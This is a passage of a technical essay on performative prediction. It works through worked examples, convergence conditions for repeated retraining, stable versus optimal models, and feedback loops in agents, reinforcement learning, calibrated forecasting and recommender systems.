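½ + μX + εθX.

The number μ measures how much the topic matters on its own. The number ε measures how much the prediction matters, perhaps because the platform gives more space to posts that it expects to do well. With μ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, a follower would click on 80% of popular posts without the platform's influence. If the platform uses θ = 0.3 and predicts 80%, the follower clicks on 83%.

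With squared error as the loss, the decoupled risk works out to

DPR(θ, θ′) = ¼ − 2θ′(μ + εθ) + θ′².

For given data, the best-fitting model is therefore θ′ = μ + εθ, and the three solutions follow from this formula:

- The static optimum is the best fit to data from the model θ = 0, which predicts 50% for everything and so has no influence. It is μ = 0.300.
- The stable model has to be the best fit to its own data, so θ = μ + εθ. This gives μ/(1 − ε) = 0.333.
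- The optimal model minimizes PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². This gives μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.375.

The table gives each model's average loss on three sets of data.

| Model | Data from θ = 0 | Data from θ = 0.333 | Data from its own deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static optimum, 0.300 | 0.1600 | 0.1400 | 0.1420 |
| Stable, 0.333 | 0.1611 | 0.1389 | 0.1389 |
| Optimal, 0.375 | 0.1656 | 0.1406 | 0.1375 |

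A different model ranks first in each column. A tester with data from before the platform had a useful model would rank 0.300 first and 0.375 last, but the order in deployment is exactly the reverse. These are the true averages, so sampling error did not cause the reversal.

The optimal model scores better than the stable model because it makes its followers easier to predict, even though its predictions are less accurate. It predicts an 87.5% chance of a click on a popular post when the true chance is 83.75%, while the stable model predicts 83.3%, which is exactly the true chance when that model is in use. The optimal model's exaggerated prediction pushes followers towards clicking on nearly all popular posts and almost no unpopular ones.

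Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of lowering the risk learning and steering. If φ is the model now in use, the performative risk of a new model θ splits into

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [PR(θ) − DPR(φ, θ)].

The first term is the new model's loss on current data, and the bracket is the change in loss that comes from the model changing the data. Suppose a developer replaces the stable model with the optimal one. The loss on current data rises by 0.0017, from 0.1389 to 0.1406, but steering lowers the loss by 0.0031. The net improvement is only about 1%, because ε is small in this example.

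Retraining never finds this improvement. Starting from 0.300, the first refit gives 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.300 = 0.330, the next gives 0.333, and later ones hardly change it. On the data at that point, 0.375 looks worse than the model already in use, so the developer has no reason to try it. For this reason, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears nothing that would challenge their views. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same comparison.

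### Why retraining can settle

In the coin example, each round of retraining cuts the distance to the stable model to a tenth. Perdomo and colleagues prove that something similar happens whenever three conditions hold:

- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if we think of them as piles of soil.
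- The loss is β-smooth. Moving a case by some amount changes the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, by at most β times that amount. The slope also can't change faster than β as θ itself changes.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex. As a function of θ it curves upwards everywhere, at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature γ, so it has a single clear minimum.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a stable model, and there is only one. The reason is that retraining brings any two starting models closer together, which we can see in three steps:

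1. Take two models that are a distance d apart and deploy each of them. Because of sensitivity, their data differ by at most εd.
2. Because of smoothness, this difference in the data changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd at any point.
3. The first refit sits where the slope is zero on the first set of data. On the second set, the slope at that point is at most βεd. Strong convexity makes the slope grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum, so the second refit is at most βεd/γ away.

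Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is below 1, mathematicians call the process a contraction. Setting one of the two models equal to the stable one gives

‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^t ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖,

where the double bars denote distance. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds bring the model about a thousand times closer to the stable one. With a factor of 0.9, the same progress can take 66 rounds, which would be over five years of monthly retraining.

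This version assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution after each deployment. Perdomo and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, but the number of cases needed in each round grows exponentially with the number of features and outcomes per case. A developer whose cases have dozens of features could never collect enough of them.

Retraining can work in situations that the theorems don't cover. Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 real credit records to build a simulated bank, whose applicants adjust three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. In one set of runs, the bank improved its model by a single small step after each deployment instead of refitting it fully. None of these runs met the theorem's limit on ε, but the model still converged when ε was small. When ε was large, neither this method nor full refitting converged.

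### What happens when a condition fails

Suppose that a model predicts a single number θ, such as a price, and that buyers respond to the forecast so that the actual price becomes

y = 1 + εθ.

With squared error, γ/β is 1. The best fit to the latest data is simply the latest price, so each refit gives θ_{t+1} = 1 + εθ_t. If ε = 0.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, where the forecast and the price agree. If ε = 1.5, the forecast runs away:

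| Retraining round | Forecast θ | Squared error on training data | Squared error after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 0 | 11.39 |

Each new model fits the most recent data perfectly but performs worse after deployment than the one before it. A developer who looks only at the third column would see nothing wrong. A stable forecast exists at −2, where the error after deployment would be zero, but retraining moves the forecast away from it. If ε is exactly 1, no forecast is stable, and retraining adds 1 in every round.

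Retraining can also go back and forth. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Similarly, if a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers all take it and it fills up, and if the app predicts a jam, they stay away and the road is clear. Retraining gives predictions of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, each wrong by the maximum amount. The sensitivity condition fails because a tiny change in the prediction around ½ switches the outcome between 0 and 1. No stable model exists, but the optimal model always predicts ½, which limits the squared error to ¼.

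This behaviour can occur even when the model has only a weak effect on the data. Suppose that θ can be anything from −1 to 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ. This loss is linear in θ, so it isn't strongly convex. If the current θ is positive, so is the outcome, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Retraining on that model's data gives a negative outcome, which moves the minimum to θ = 1. Retraining keeps jumping between the two ends however small ε is, because the location of the minimum depends only on whether the line slopes up or down, not on how steep it is.

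Perdomo and colleagues show that adding a penalty for moving θ away from its starting value fixes this failure if ε is below 1. The penalty gives the loss enough curvature for retraining to converge, and the resulting model is close to optimal when ε is small.

### How far a stable model can be from the optimal one

In the coin example, the stable and optimal models were 0.042 apart. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general limit on this distance,

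‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ,

where L_z is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. The proof weighs learning against steering. Suppose the two models are a distance d apart. On the stable model's data, the optimal model must have a loss at least γd²/2 higher, because the loss curves upwards from its minimum. By changing the data, it can gain at most L_zεd. It has the lower performative risk overall, so the gain must cover the cost, and this is only possible if d is at most 2L_zε/γ.

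For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, this gives an upper limit of 0.2 on the distance, about five times the true value. The limit is useful when predictions have little effect on the data. Miller and colleagues point out that in other cases the limit rules out no distance, and that a stable model can then be the worst one available.

Their example works for any γ and β, but it is easier to follow with numbers and a story. Suppose the shop can devote a share θ of its posts, between 0 and 1, to a new style of mug. Followers develop a taste z for the style in proportion to how much of it they see, so z = 0.7θ. The shop's loss is

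ℓ(z; θ) = −θz + θ²/2,

where the first term is income from followers who like the style and the second is the cost of making the mugs. A negative loss is a profit. At θ = 1 the taste is 0.7, and the shop makes 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

Now the shop retrains. Given a taste of 0.7, the best choice is θ = 0.7, which would earn a profit of 0.245 if the taste stayed the same. But when the shop cuts back, the taste drops to 0.49, and the actual profit is 0.098. The next refit gives θ = 0.49, which earns 0.048. Each refit raises the profit predicted from the latest data but lowers the actual profit. By the theorem, the process converges because ε = 0.7 is below γ/β = 1. It converges to θ = 0, where there are no mugs, no taste for them and no profit, which is the worst result of any choice.

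Here the performative risk is

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²,

so the stable model at 0 is the best one when ε is below γ/(2β) and the worst one when ε is above it. Between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining reliably leads to the worst model. By allowing larger values of θ, we can make the difference in profit as large as we like.

Convergence alone is weak evidence that a system works well. A model may stop changing from one retraining to the next only because its data no longer include any evidence against it.

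However, a developer shouldn't simply aim for the optimal model instead. Performative risk includes only what the loss measures, and a model can lower it by pushing people into whatever state is easiest to predict. Another of Miller and colleagues' examples is an extreme case. Outcomes are random, and both their average and their spread are proportional to θ. The average outcome always matches the prediction, so every model is stable. The optimal model is θ = 0, which predicts zero for everyone and has no error because it causes every outcome to be zero. If the outcomes were exam marks, the most accurate model would make every student fail. Miller and colleagues mention a milder form of this, in which a prediction that a student will do badly discourages them from studying.

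The loss function in the theory therefore has the same weakness as an agent's objective. Miller and colleagues say that in real applications, the choice of loss should account for a model's effects on people as well as its accuracy, but the theory doesn't say how.

### When the performative risk is convex

Even with a suitable loss, the optimal model can be hard to find. Retraining fails to find it because it follows only half of the slope. A small change in θ alters the loss on current data, and it also alters the data. In the coin example, the slope of the performative risk is

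[2θ − 2(μ + εθ)] − 2εθ.

Retraining stops at θ = 0.333, where the bracket is zero. The second term is −0.067 there, so increasing θ would lower the risk further. To find the optimum, the developer needs to estimate that second term.

The search is much easier if the performative risk is convex, which means that its graph is shaped like a bowl. A search that keeps going downhill in a bowl ends up at the bottom, but on an uneven surface it may get stuck in a small dip. A convex loss isn't enough to make the performative risk convex. In the mug example with ε = 0.7, the loss is convex, but the graph of the performative risk is an upside-down bowl.

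Miller and colleagues found a condition under which the performative risk is convex whenever

ε ≤ γ/(2β),

which is half the limit for retraining to converge. They call this condition mixture dominance. Suppose we blend two models by averaging their parameters. The condition requires that, for any fixed model we choose to score, the data from the blend are no harder than a corresponding mix of data from the two originals. The coin satisfies it. The coefficient of θ² in its performative risk is 1 − 2ε, and this turns negative exactly when ε passes ½, which is γ/(2β) for the coin.

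Some systems have a convex performative risk no matter how strongly predictions affect the data. Miller and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts the winning margin in an election, when forecasting a large margin persuades some people to stay at home. If the forecast shifts the average result by an amount proportional to θ, and the loss is squared error, the performative risk is convex for any size of shift.

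Convexity of the performative risk helps a developer find the optimal model, but it doesn't bring the stable model any closer to the optimal one. Suppose that outcomes average 10 regardless of the forecast, but a forecast of θ gives them a standard deviation of θ, as might happen if high forecasts attracted speculators. Retraining settles on 10, the average outcome. With half the squared error as the loss, the performative risk is convex in θ and equals 50 at the stable forecast of 10. The optimal forecast is 5, which is too low on average but makes outcomes vary less, and its risk is 25.

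To find the minimum, Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method. The developer first deploys a series of randomly chosen models and uses the results to estimate how the data respond to θ. The developer then computes the best model using this estimate in place of the real distribution map. In a version of the simulated bank, a few thousand samples were enough for this method, while a search by trial and error had not fully converged after a million. Two retraining methods ended up with lower accuracy than either.

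Miller and colleagues take the bank results as further evidence that stable models perform worse than optimal ones. But in one of their two settings, ε was only 0.0001, so by the distance limit above, the stable and optimal models should be almost identical unless L_z is thousands of times larger than γ. The lower accuracy may have more to do with how well the retraining methods ran than with the stable model they were approaching. The other setting, with ε = 100, is more convincing. The retraining methods made no significant progress there after about 10,000 samples, while the two-stage method did only slightly worse than before.

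### Neural networks and agents

The convergence theorem requires a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters. Neural networks, including language models, don't meet this requirement, because very different sets of weights can work equally well. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by describing a model by its predictions instead of its weights, since squared error is strongly convex in the prediction for any kind of model. This description is also more realistic, because a loan applicant reacts to the bank's decision without seeing the model's weights.

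Their theorem guarantees that retraining converges if

√(Cε) · M/γ < 1.

Here γ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the prediction, and M is the loss's steepest possible slope. C limits how rare a deployment can make any kind of case compared with the original data. The sensitivity ε now compares changes in the data with changes in the predictions, with changes in the data measured by the χ² divergence. This is stricter than the earth mover's distance because it becomes infinite if one model leads to cases that never occur under another. Mofakhami and colleagues show that the earth mover's distance would not work here by giving an example in which retraining alternates between two models forever.

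This form of the theorem requires the model class to contain every blend of any two of its prediction functions, which isn't generally true of neural networks of a fixed size. For those networks, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for squared error, under a condition twice as strict. Retraining then brings the network into a region around a stable solution, and the region is smaller for networks that can approximate the ideal predictions more closely.

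The experiment used credit data and a small network with six hidden units. In the simulation, a rejected applicant tries again with some features copied from another person, and the chance of rejection is the network's prediction plus a constant δ. The weaker result guarantees convergence when δ is above 0.67, and the network did converge at 0.7 and 0.9. But δ is the minimum chance of rejection, so at 0.7 every applicant faces at least a 70% chance of rejection whatever the network predicts. The guarantee therefore covers only cases where the model has fairly little influence on who has to reapply. It also concerns only stability, so it doesn't establish whether the resulting network performs well.

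The basic definitions also cover agents. Perdomo and colleagues note that θ can be a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and z can be the whole sequence of states and actions it produces. For the shop's agent, θ would include the weights, the instruction and the harness, and z would be a full history of posts and clicks. The performative risk is then the agent's average loss over the histories it creates.

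The guarantees are harder to apply because a developer would need a value for ε, which means knowing how the data would change under models that nobody has deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records a distribution map, and most experiments in the field add an invented response to a fixed set of real records. A developer who retrains an agent on its own successes therefore can't look up whether ε is below γ/β. They can still compare each version's loss on its training data with its loss after release, the comparison that exposed the runaway price forecast.

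## What changes when feedback is strong, delayed or costly to observe

To apply these results to a language model agent, a developer must first decide what θ stands for. In the coin and credit examples, θ was a short list of numbers that changed only when somebody retrained the model. An agent's behaviour depends on several parts that change at different times. In each row of the table, D(θ) would be the mix of situations the agent then meets, such as the click counts and complaints in the shop agent's input.

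| If θ is | A new θ appears when | Where this reading comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | A developer trains the model on new data | The standard theory |
| The prompt | A person or an optimizer rewrites the instruction | Inference |
| The stored memory | The agent writes to its notes | Inference |
| The whole policy | Any of these changes | Perdomo and colleagues |

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the two middle rows. In one experiment, θ is a small router that determines how a language model answers each question, so the system changes while the model's weights stay the same.

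Most of the guarantees don't carry over to agents. The convergence theorem requires the loss to be strongly convex in the model's weights, which a language model's loss isn't. The condition barely makes sense for prompts, because there is no text halfway between two instructions. A developer could instead call two prompts close if the agent behaves similarly under both, much as Mofakhami and colleagues compare networks by their predictions. But changing one word can change the behaviour a lot, and the developer would still need to know how strongly the audience responds.

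Stored memory is even harder to handle. An agent that edits its notes after every post has a new θ each day, before its followers have reacted to the old one. It also doesn't choose the notes that minimize a loss. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, the models mostly copied their earlier attempts, whatever the scores. It is probably better to use θ only for the parts a developer sets and to treat the notes, like the followers, as part of the environment. Then θ can stay fixed while the data keep changing. The basic definitions don't allow for this, but an extension of them does.

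### When the audience remembers earlier versions

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map,

D_t = Tr(D_{t−1}; θ_t),

so the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. One of their examples is a population in which a fixed share of the response catches up with the current model in each round. If that share is a tenth, a new model has had 10% of its eventual effect after one round and 88% after twenty. In another example, some groups hear about changes later than others, so some loan applicants are still adjusting to a model that the bank has already replaced.

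Memory can make retraining unstable when it would otherwise settle. Recall the price forecast, where buyers' reactions produced a price of 1 + εθ. Brown and colleagues study almost the same case, but let the price also depend on the previous one:

y_t = 1 + εy_{t−1} + εθ_t.

Suppose ε = 0.6. Without memory, retraining from a forecast of 1 gives forecasts of 1.6, 1.96 and so on, approaching 2.5. With memory, each refit still forecasts the latest price, so θ_{t+1} = 1 + 1.2θ_t, and the forecasts go 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing. Memory lowers the threshold that ε must stay below for retraining to converge from 1 to ½.

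Waiting for the price to settle before each retraining doesn't help. If the developer holds the forecast at θ, the price eventually reaches 2.5 + 1.5θ. Raising the forecast by 1 raises the price by 0.6 in the first round but by 1.5 in the long run. A tester who measured the response after one round would conclude that retraining was safe.

Brown and colleagues prove that, in the general case, retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. They score a model by its long-run loss, which is its loss after the data have settled with that model in place. Their upper bound on the distance between stable and optimal models is 2L_zε/(γ(1 − ε)), which is twice the earlier bound when ε is ½.

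They also added delays to the simulated bank, with one group of applicants reacting to the current model, a second to the previous one and a third to the one before that. Unless applicants responded very strongly, accuracy became high well before the model stopped changing. All three groups started with identical records, but with a medium response the fastest group received about 2.4% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown.

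Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists in practice, let alone measure its sensitivity. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) avoids the problem by letting the data depend in any way on the whole history of models. A sequence of models then counts as stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced. This kind of stability is easier to achieve, but it does not account for the different data that the fixed model would have produced.

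### Policies that act over many steps

An agent's early actions affect which decisions it faces later, and models of a single prediction leave this out. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stateful prediction has the form of a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical framework for sequential decisions. The state is the current data distribution, and the action is the choice of which model to deploy.

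In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022), the agent acts over a sequence of steps. A policy π replaces θ, and deploying π produces an environment M(π) with its own rewards and transition probabilities. Let V(π, π′) be the average total reward that policy π′ would earn in the environment that π produces. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) defines a stable policy π_S as one for which no π′ makes V(π_S, π′) higher than V(π_S, π_S), and an optimal policy as one that maximizes V(π, π).

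Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated optimization with a penalty term converges to a stable policy if the environment's response meets certain conditions. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all earlier work in this area aimed for stable policies, even though these can be suboptimal.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, examines which kinds of stability are possible if the environment can respond in any way, including with sudden jumps. The agent may use a mixture of policies, drawing one at random at the start of each run. Some mixture is always locally stable, which roughly means that small changes to its decisions wouldn't raise its reward. Global stability requires that no other complete policy would do better in the same environments, and sometimes no mixture achieves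 it.

Mandal proves this with a chain of decisions. In a ten-step example, an agent must survive every step to earn any reward, and at each step it presses the left or the right button. One button is safe and the other ends the run half the time. The environment responds to the agent's policy by putting the risk on whichever button the agent is more likely to press.

The best the agent can do is press almost at random, leaning very slightly left in half of its runs and right in the others. It then survives each step 75% of the time and all ten steps about 6% of the time. Changing one decision doesn't help, because each button is safe in half of the runs. But an agent that always pressed left in these environments would survive all ten steps about 50% of the time.

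If the agent adopted that policy, the environment would make the left button risky, and the agent would survive about one run in a thousand. An evaluator who replayed the new policy in the recorded environments would overestimate its success by a factor of about 500.

Mandal shows that an agent can get close to global stability if its policy changes the transition probabilities only slightly. If these probabilities stay within a distance ε_P of some reference, the remaining shortfall in reward is at most about γε_P/(1 − γ)³, where the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. For γ = 0.9, which corresponds to looking about ten steps ahead, this bound is useful only when ε_P is below roughly 0.01, because otherwise it exceeds the largest possible total reward.

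Mandal describes a shortfall proportional to ε_P as unavoidable, but the proof covers only learners that see a limited number of runs. With more data the shortfall might be smaller, although the chain example shows it can't always be zero.

### How a penalty controls strong feedback

Most of the results so far need the model's influence to be weak. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Moritz Hardt shows that retraining can also settle when the influence is strong, if some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model.

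Suppose a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video x. Let f*(x) be the video's quality, which the platform can't affect. The platform gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time, so when it uses model f_t, the average watch time is

m(x) = αf*(x) + βf_t(x).

The number α measures how much quality matters, and β measures the strength of the feedback. The platform then retrains by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty, δf(x)², on large predictions. For one video, the best prediction a minimizes

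(a − m)² + δa².

The slope of this expression is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero at a = m/(1 + δ). Substituting for m gives the next model:

f_{t+1} = (αf* + βf_t)/(1 + δ).

The platform may also change how often people see each video. This doesn't affect the result as long as every video keeps some viewers and the model is flexible enough to fit each one separately.

Each round multiplies the distance to the resting point by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges whenever |β| is less than 1 + δ. The penalty limits how much the last model influences the next one, whereas developers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise.

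The runaway price forecast is a special case with αf* = 1 and β = 1.5. With a penalty of δ = 1, retraining from 0 gives forecasts of 0.5, 0.875, 1.16 and so on towards 2. The penalty stops the runaway, but when the forecast is 2, the actual price is 4.

This may not matter for videos, because at the resting point every prediction is the same multiple of quality, α/(1 + δ − β), so the platform still ranks the videos correctly. In an example from Hardt, clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality, and repeated retraining still ends up ranking by quality. Convergence would be slow, since if each round leaves 90% of the error, reducing the initial error to a tenth takes 22 rounds.

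Hardt also recovers the stable model of the original, unpenalized problem by multiplying the predictions by (1 + δ − β)/(1 − β). In the price example, this turns 2 into −2, the stable forecast that plain retraining moved away from. But when β is above 1, this factor is negative, so the recovered model ranks the worst videos first. It is stable because the platform then promotes those videos so heavily that people watch them the most. A developer with feedback this strong should keep the penalized model.

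The correct ranking also depends on β being the same for every video. Suppose video A has a stable component αf* of 1 and a β of 0.9, perhaps because its title makes people click wherever they see it, while video B has a stable component of 2 and a β of 0.5. By Hardt's formula for varying feedback, retraining without a penalty gives predictions of 10 for A and 4 for B. With a penalty of δ = 1, the predictions are 0.91 and 1.33, which restores the correct order. Even then, the stable component is only the part of watch time that the platform doesn't cause, which may be a poor measure of what viewers value.

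Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If 10% of each training set is fresh text from a fixed source and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's distance from that source shrinks by 10% each round. If developers instead keep all the old data and add to it in the same proportions, the distance after t rounds shrinks roughly as t^(−0.1). Reducing it to a tenth of its initial value would take on the order of ten billion rounds. Even this estimate could be optimistic, because the fresh text may come from people whom earlier models influenced.

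### Measuring the feedback from three models

The update rule also lets a developer measure β without an experiment. Subtracting one round's equation from the next cancels the quality term:

f_{t+2} − f_{t+1} = [β/(1 + δ)](f_{t+1} − f_t).

Three successive models are therefore enough to estimate β. In the penalized price example, the first three forecasts were 0, 0.5 and 0.875. The second change is 0.75 times the first, and multiplying by 1 + δ = 2 gives the correct β of 1.5. In practice each model contains sampling error, which matters most when retraining has nearly settled, because the changes between forecasts are then tiny.

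The calculation fails if the response or the stable component changes between rounds. Suppose the shop's clicks rise from 40 to 50 to 60 as December approaches, and its forecasts have no effect on them. If each round's model predicts the latest figure, the forecasts will also rise by 10 each round, so the formula gives β = 1 although the true value is 0.

Memory causes a different error. In Brown and colleagues' price example, the formula gives 1.2. That value correctly indicates that retraining will diverge, but matches neither the immediate response of 0.6 nor the long-run response of 1.5.

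Retraining is more robust to such changes. Hardt proves that the effect of the first model still fades if the absolute value of β always stays below 1 + δ by some margin. The models may then keep changing with the environment and never settle at a single point.

### How many deployments a stable mixture needs

Deployments are often scarcer than data. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) observe that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. They also argue that people's responses often change abruptly after a small change in a prediction. For example, if doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a threshold, a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a patient gets treated.

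They therefore look for a stable mixture of models. The developer repeatedly draws a model at random from the mixture and deploys it. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the resulting data. This solves the earlier traffic problem, which had no single stable prediction. Suppose the app predicts slightly less than ½ on half the days and slightly more on the others. The road is then jammed half the time, and no fixed prediction does much better than the app's alternating ones.

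Farina and Perdomo's method finds such mixtures by repeatedly narrowing the search:

1. The developer deploys a candidate model and collects data.
2. From the data, they estimate the slope of the loss, which gives the direction in which other models would have done worse.
3. They discard the candidates on that side and pick the next one from those that remain.
4. When little is left, they compute how often to use each tested model. This step needs no further deployments.

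Let d be the number of parameters and η the largest shortfall from stability the developer will accept. The method needs about d log(1/η) deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The earlier approach needed a number of deployments that grows as a power of 1/η. For ten parameters and η = 0.001, d log(1/η) is about 70, while 1/η² is a million. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, when η is smaller than 1/d, no method can do much better against every possible response.

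A language model with billions of weights would need billions of deployments under this formula, so the method is realistic for an agent only if θ consists of a few numerical settings, such as how often to post or how large a discount to offer.

The loss must also be convex. Farina and Perdomo show that otherwise even an approximately stable mixture may not exist. For example, suppose a clothing label wants to look different from what people wear, but people copy whatever it sells. Let its style θ be a number from 0 to 1, let z be what people wear, and let the loss be 1 − (z − θ)². Since z always equals θ, the label always has the maximum loss of 1. Whatever mixture of styles it has used, either 0 or 1 is at least ½ from the average style, so always using that style would have lowered the average loss by at least ¼ if people had worn the same clothes. An agent that needs to stand out among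 accounts that imitate it could face the same problem.

### Accurate predictions that are still bad

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that, despite Morgenstern's doubts, an efficient algorithm can find forecasts that are accurate in one important sense. The forecasts are calibrated, both overall and within groups chosen in advance, so events with a forecast of 70% happen about 70% of the time. This holds however people respond to the forecasts, even if their responses jump suddenly, as long as the forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the features. The forecaster may have to randomize.

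However, calibrated forecasts can be nearly useless. In Perdomo's example, a forecast p makes an event happen with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most ½, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. Every fixed forecast is off by one percentage point. A forecaster who switches at random between ½ and a number just above it is right on average, but has a squared error of about ¼, no better than guessing on a coin toss. Always forecasting 0 would make the event happen 1% of the time, for a squared error of 0.01. The calibrated forecaster's performative risk is therefore close to the worst possible.

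A forecast of 1 also has an error of 0.01. If the event is a bank failure, the two best forecasts are equally accurate, but the forecast of 1 almost guarantees that the bank fails. An evaluator who checked only calibration would prefer the coin-toss forecast to both.

### Errors that carry over from one round to the next

The update rules above treat each model as an exact fit, but developers fit models to samples. Gao and colleagues work out how this affects the uncertainty. Sampling error makes the first retrained model slightly wrong, so deploying it produces slightly different data than the exact model would have. The second model then has its own sampling error plus part of the first model's error.

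With a single parameter, let g be how far the next model moves when the current one moves by one unit, and let σ² be the variance from one round of sampling. The total variance follows

V_{t+1} = g²V_t + σ².

If g and σ² stay roughly constant, the variance settles at σ²/(1 − g²). An ordinary confidence interval uses only σ², so it is too narrow. In a simulated lending market with strong feedback, Gao and colleagues measured a g of about 0.57. With that value, the formula gives a standard error 1.22 times the ordinary one, so ordinary 95% intervals should cover the target only about 89% of the time. Over 10,000 simulated runs, they covered it 88.8% of the time. Including the carried-over error raised coverage to 94.7%.

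Intervals can also fail because they target the wrong model. A developer who retrains once gets an interval for the model that one exact retraining would give, which may be far from the stable model. The table shows how often each kind of interval contained the stable model.

| Interval | Lending market, strong feedback | Language model router |
|---|---|---|
| After one retraining | 4.4% | 84.9% |
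| After many, ignoring carried-over error | 92.1% | 98.60% |
| After many, including it | 96.6% | 98.61% |

The intervals after many rounds can exceed 95% because Gao and colleagues widen them to allow for the remaining distance to the stable model.

The router experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with a fast and a slow answering mode. The router chose a mode at random for each of five attempts at a question, with probabilities that depended on the question. The mode of the best attempt became the training label for the next router. The router therefore influenced the labels, because a mode it chose more often had more chances to win. This feedback was weak, with a g of about 0.07, so carried-over error added less than 1% to the variance. Retraining more than once still mattered. The experiment had no users, and the questions and answering modes stayed the same.

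A stable router can be known precisely and still perform poorly. Gao and colleagues scored answers for correctness, minus a small penalty for length. On school maths problems, the stable router chose the slow mode 56% of the time and averaged 0.452, up from 0.413 with an even split, while the slow mode alone averaged 0.713. On commonsense questions, the slow mode alone averaged 0.571 and the router 0.539. The design required the router to give each mode at least a 10% chance, but choosing the slow mode 90% of the time would still have scored about 0.65 on the maths problems. The router's training loss rewarded it for predicting which mode would win but included a penalty that pulled it towards an even split, so retraining settled on a router that a simple fixed rule could beat.

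## What recommender systems show about repeated feedback

Gao and colleagues' router learned from data that its own choices had shaped, but it had no users. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which films, songs or products a site shows each visitor, have the same kind of loop with an audience in it. One round goes like this:

1. The system predicts how much each user would like each item and puts the most promising items at the top of that user's list.
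2. The user chooses something, usually from near the top.
3. The site records the choice.
4. The developer retrains the system on all the records so far, and the new predictions decide what users see next.

A recommender system's records never show what users would have chosen from a different list. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives an example of two users, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. By chance the system first shows both of them a drama, and both rate it highly. It then shows them more dramas, which they also like, and ends up treating them as having the same taste. A test on its own records would miss this mistake because the system's predictions about dramas are correct.

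### Retraining and similarity between users

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never change. Ten new items appear each round, and each user takes one item they haven't taken before. To choose, a user multiplies the value they expect from each item by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's place in the list. A user therefore picks the tenth item over the first only if they expect it to be more than six times as valuable. Users already know roughly 98% of an item's value, so nearly all of the recommender's influence comes from the order of the list.

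The simulation compared four ordinary methods with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on users' true preferences. The four methods recommended items that were popular, that matched the user's profile, that the user's friends had chosen, or that matrix factorization selected. Matrix factorization describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers, learned from past choices, and multiplies the two lists to predict how well the item suits the user.

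To measure homogenization, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the system considered most similar and computed the Jaccard index of their choices:

J = (items both chose) / (items at least one of them chose).

They then subtracted the index the same pair would have had with ideal recommendations. A positive result means the two users behave more alike than their tastes explain.

When the developer trained the system once, after 50 rounds without recommendations, similarity between users rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When the developer retrained it in every round from the eleventh to the hundredth, every method except random recommendation made users too similar, and the excess kept growing. With randomly paired users, the popularity method had the largest effect and profile matching had the smallest.

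But the two schedules differ in more than retraining. The system that trained once started with five times as many rounds of uninfluenced data. It also kept recommending from the same ageing set of items, and since users never take an item twice, its influence may have faded for that reason alone. The comparison fits the idea that repeated feedback homogenizes users, but it doesn't isolate that effect.

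The evidence on utility, the value users get from their choices, is also indirect. Homogenization increased without a matching gain in utility, and the users whose utility fell furthest short of the ideal were generally those whose behaviour had moved closest to their neighbours'. Bad predictions about people with unusual tastes could cause both the lost utility and the convergence. Whatever the cause, an average over all users would not show which users lost the most.

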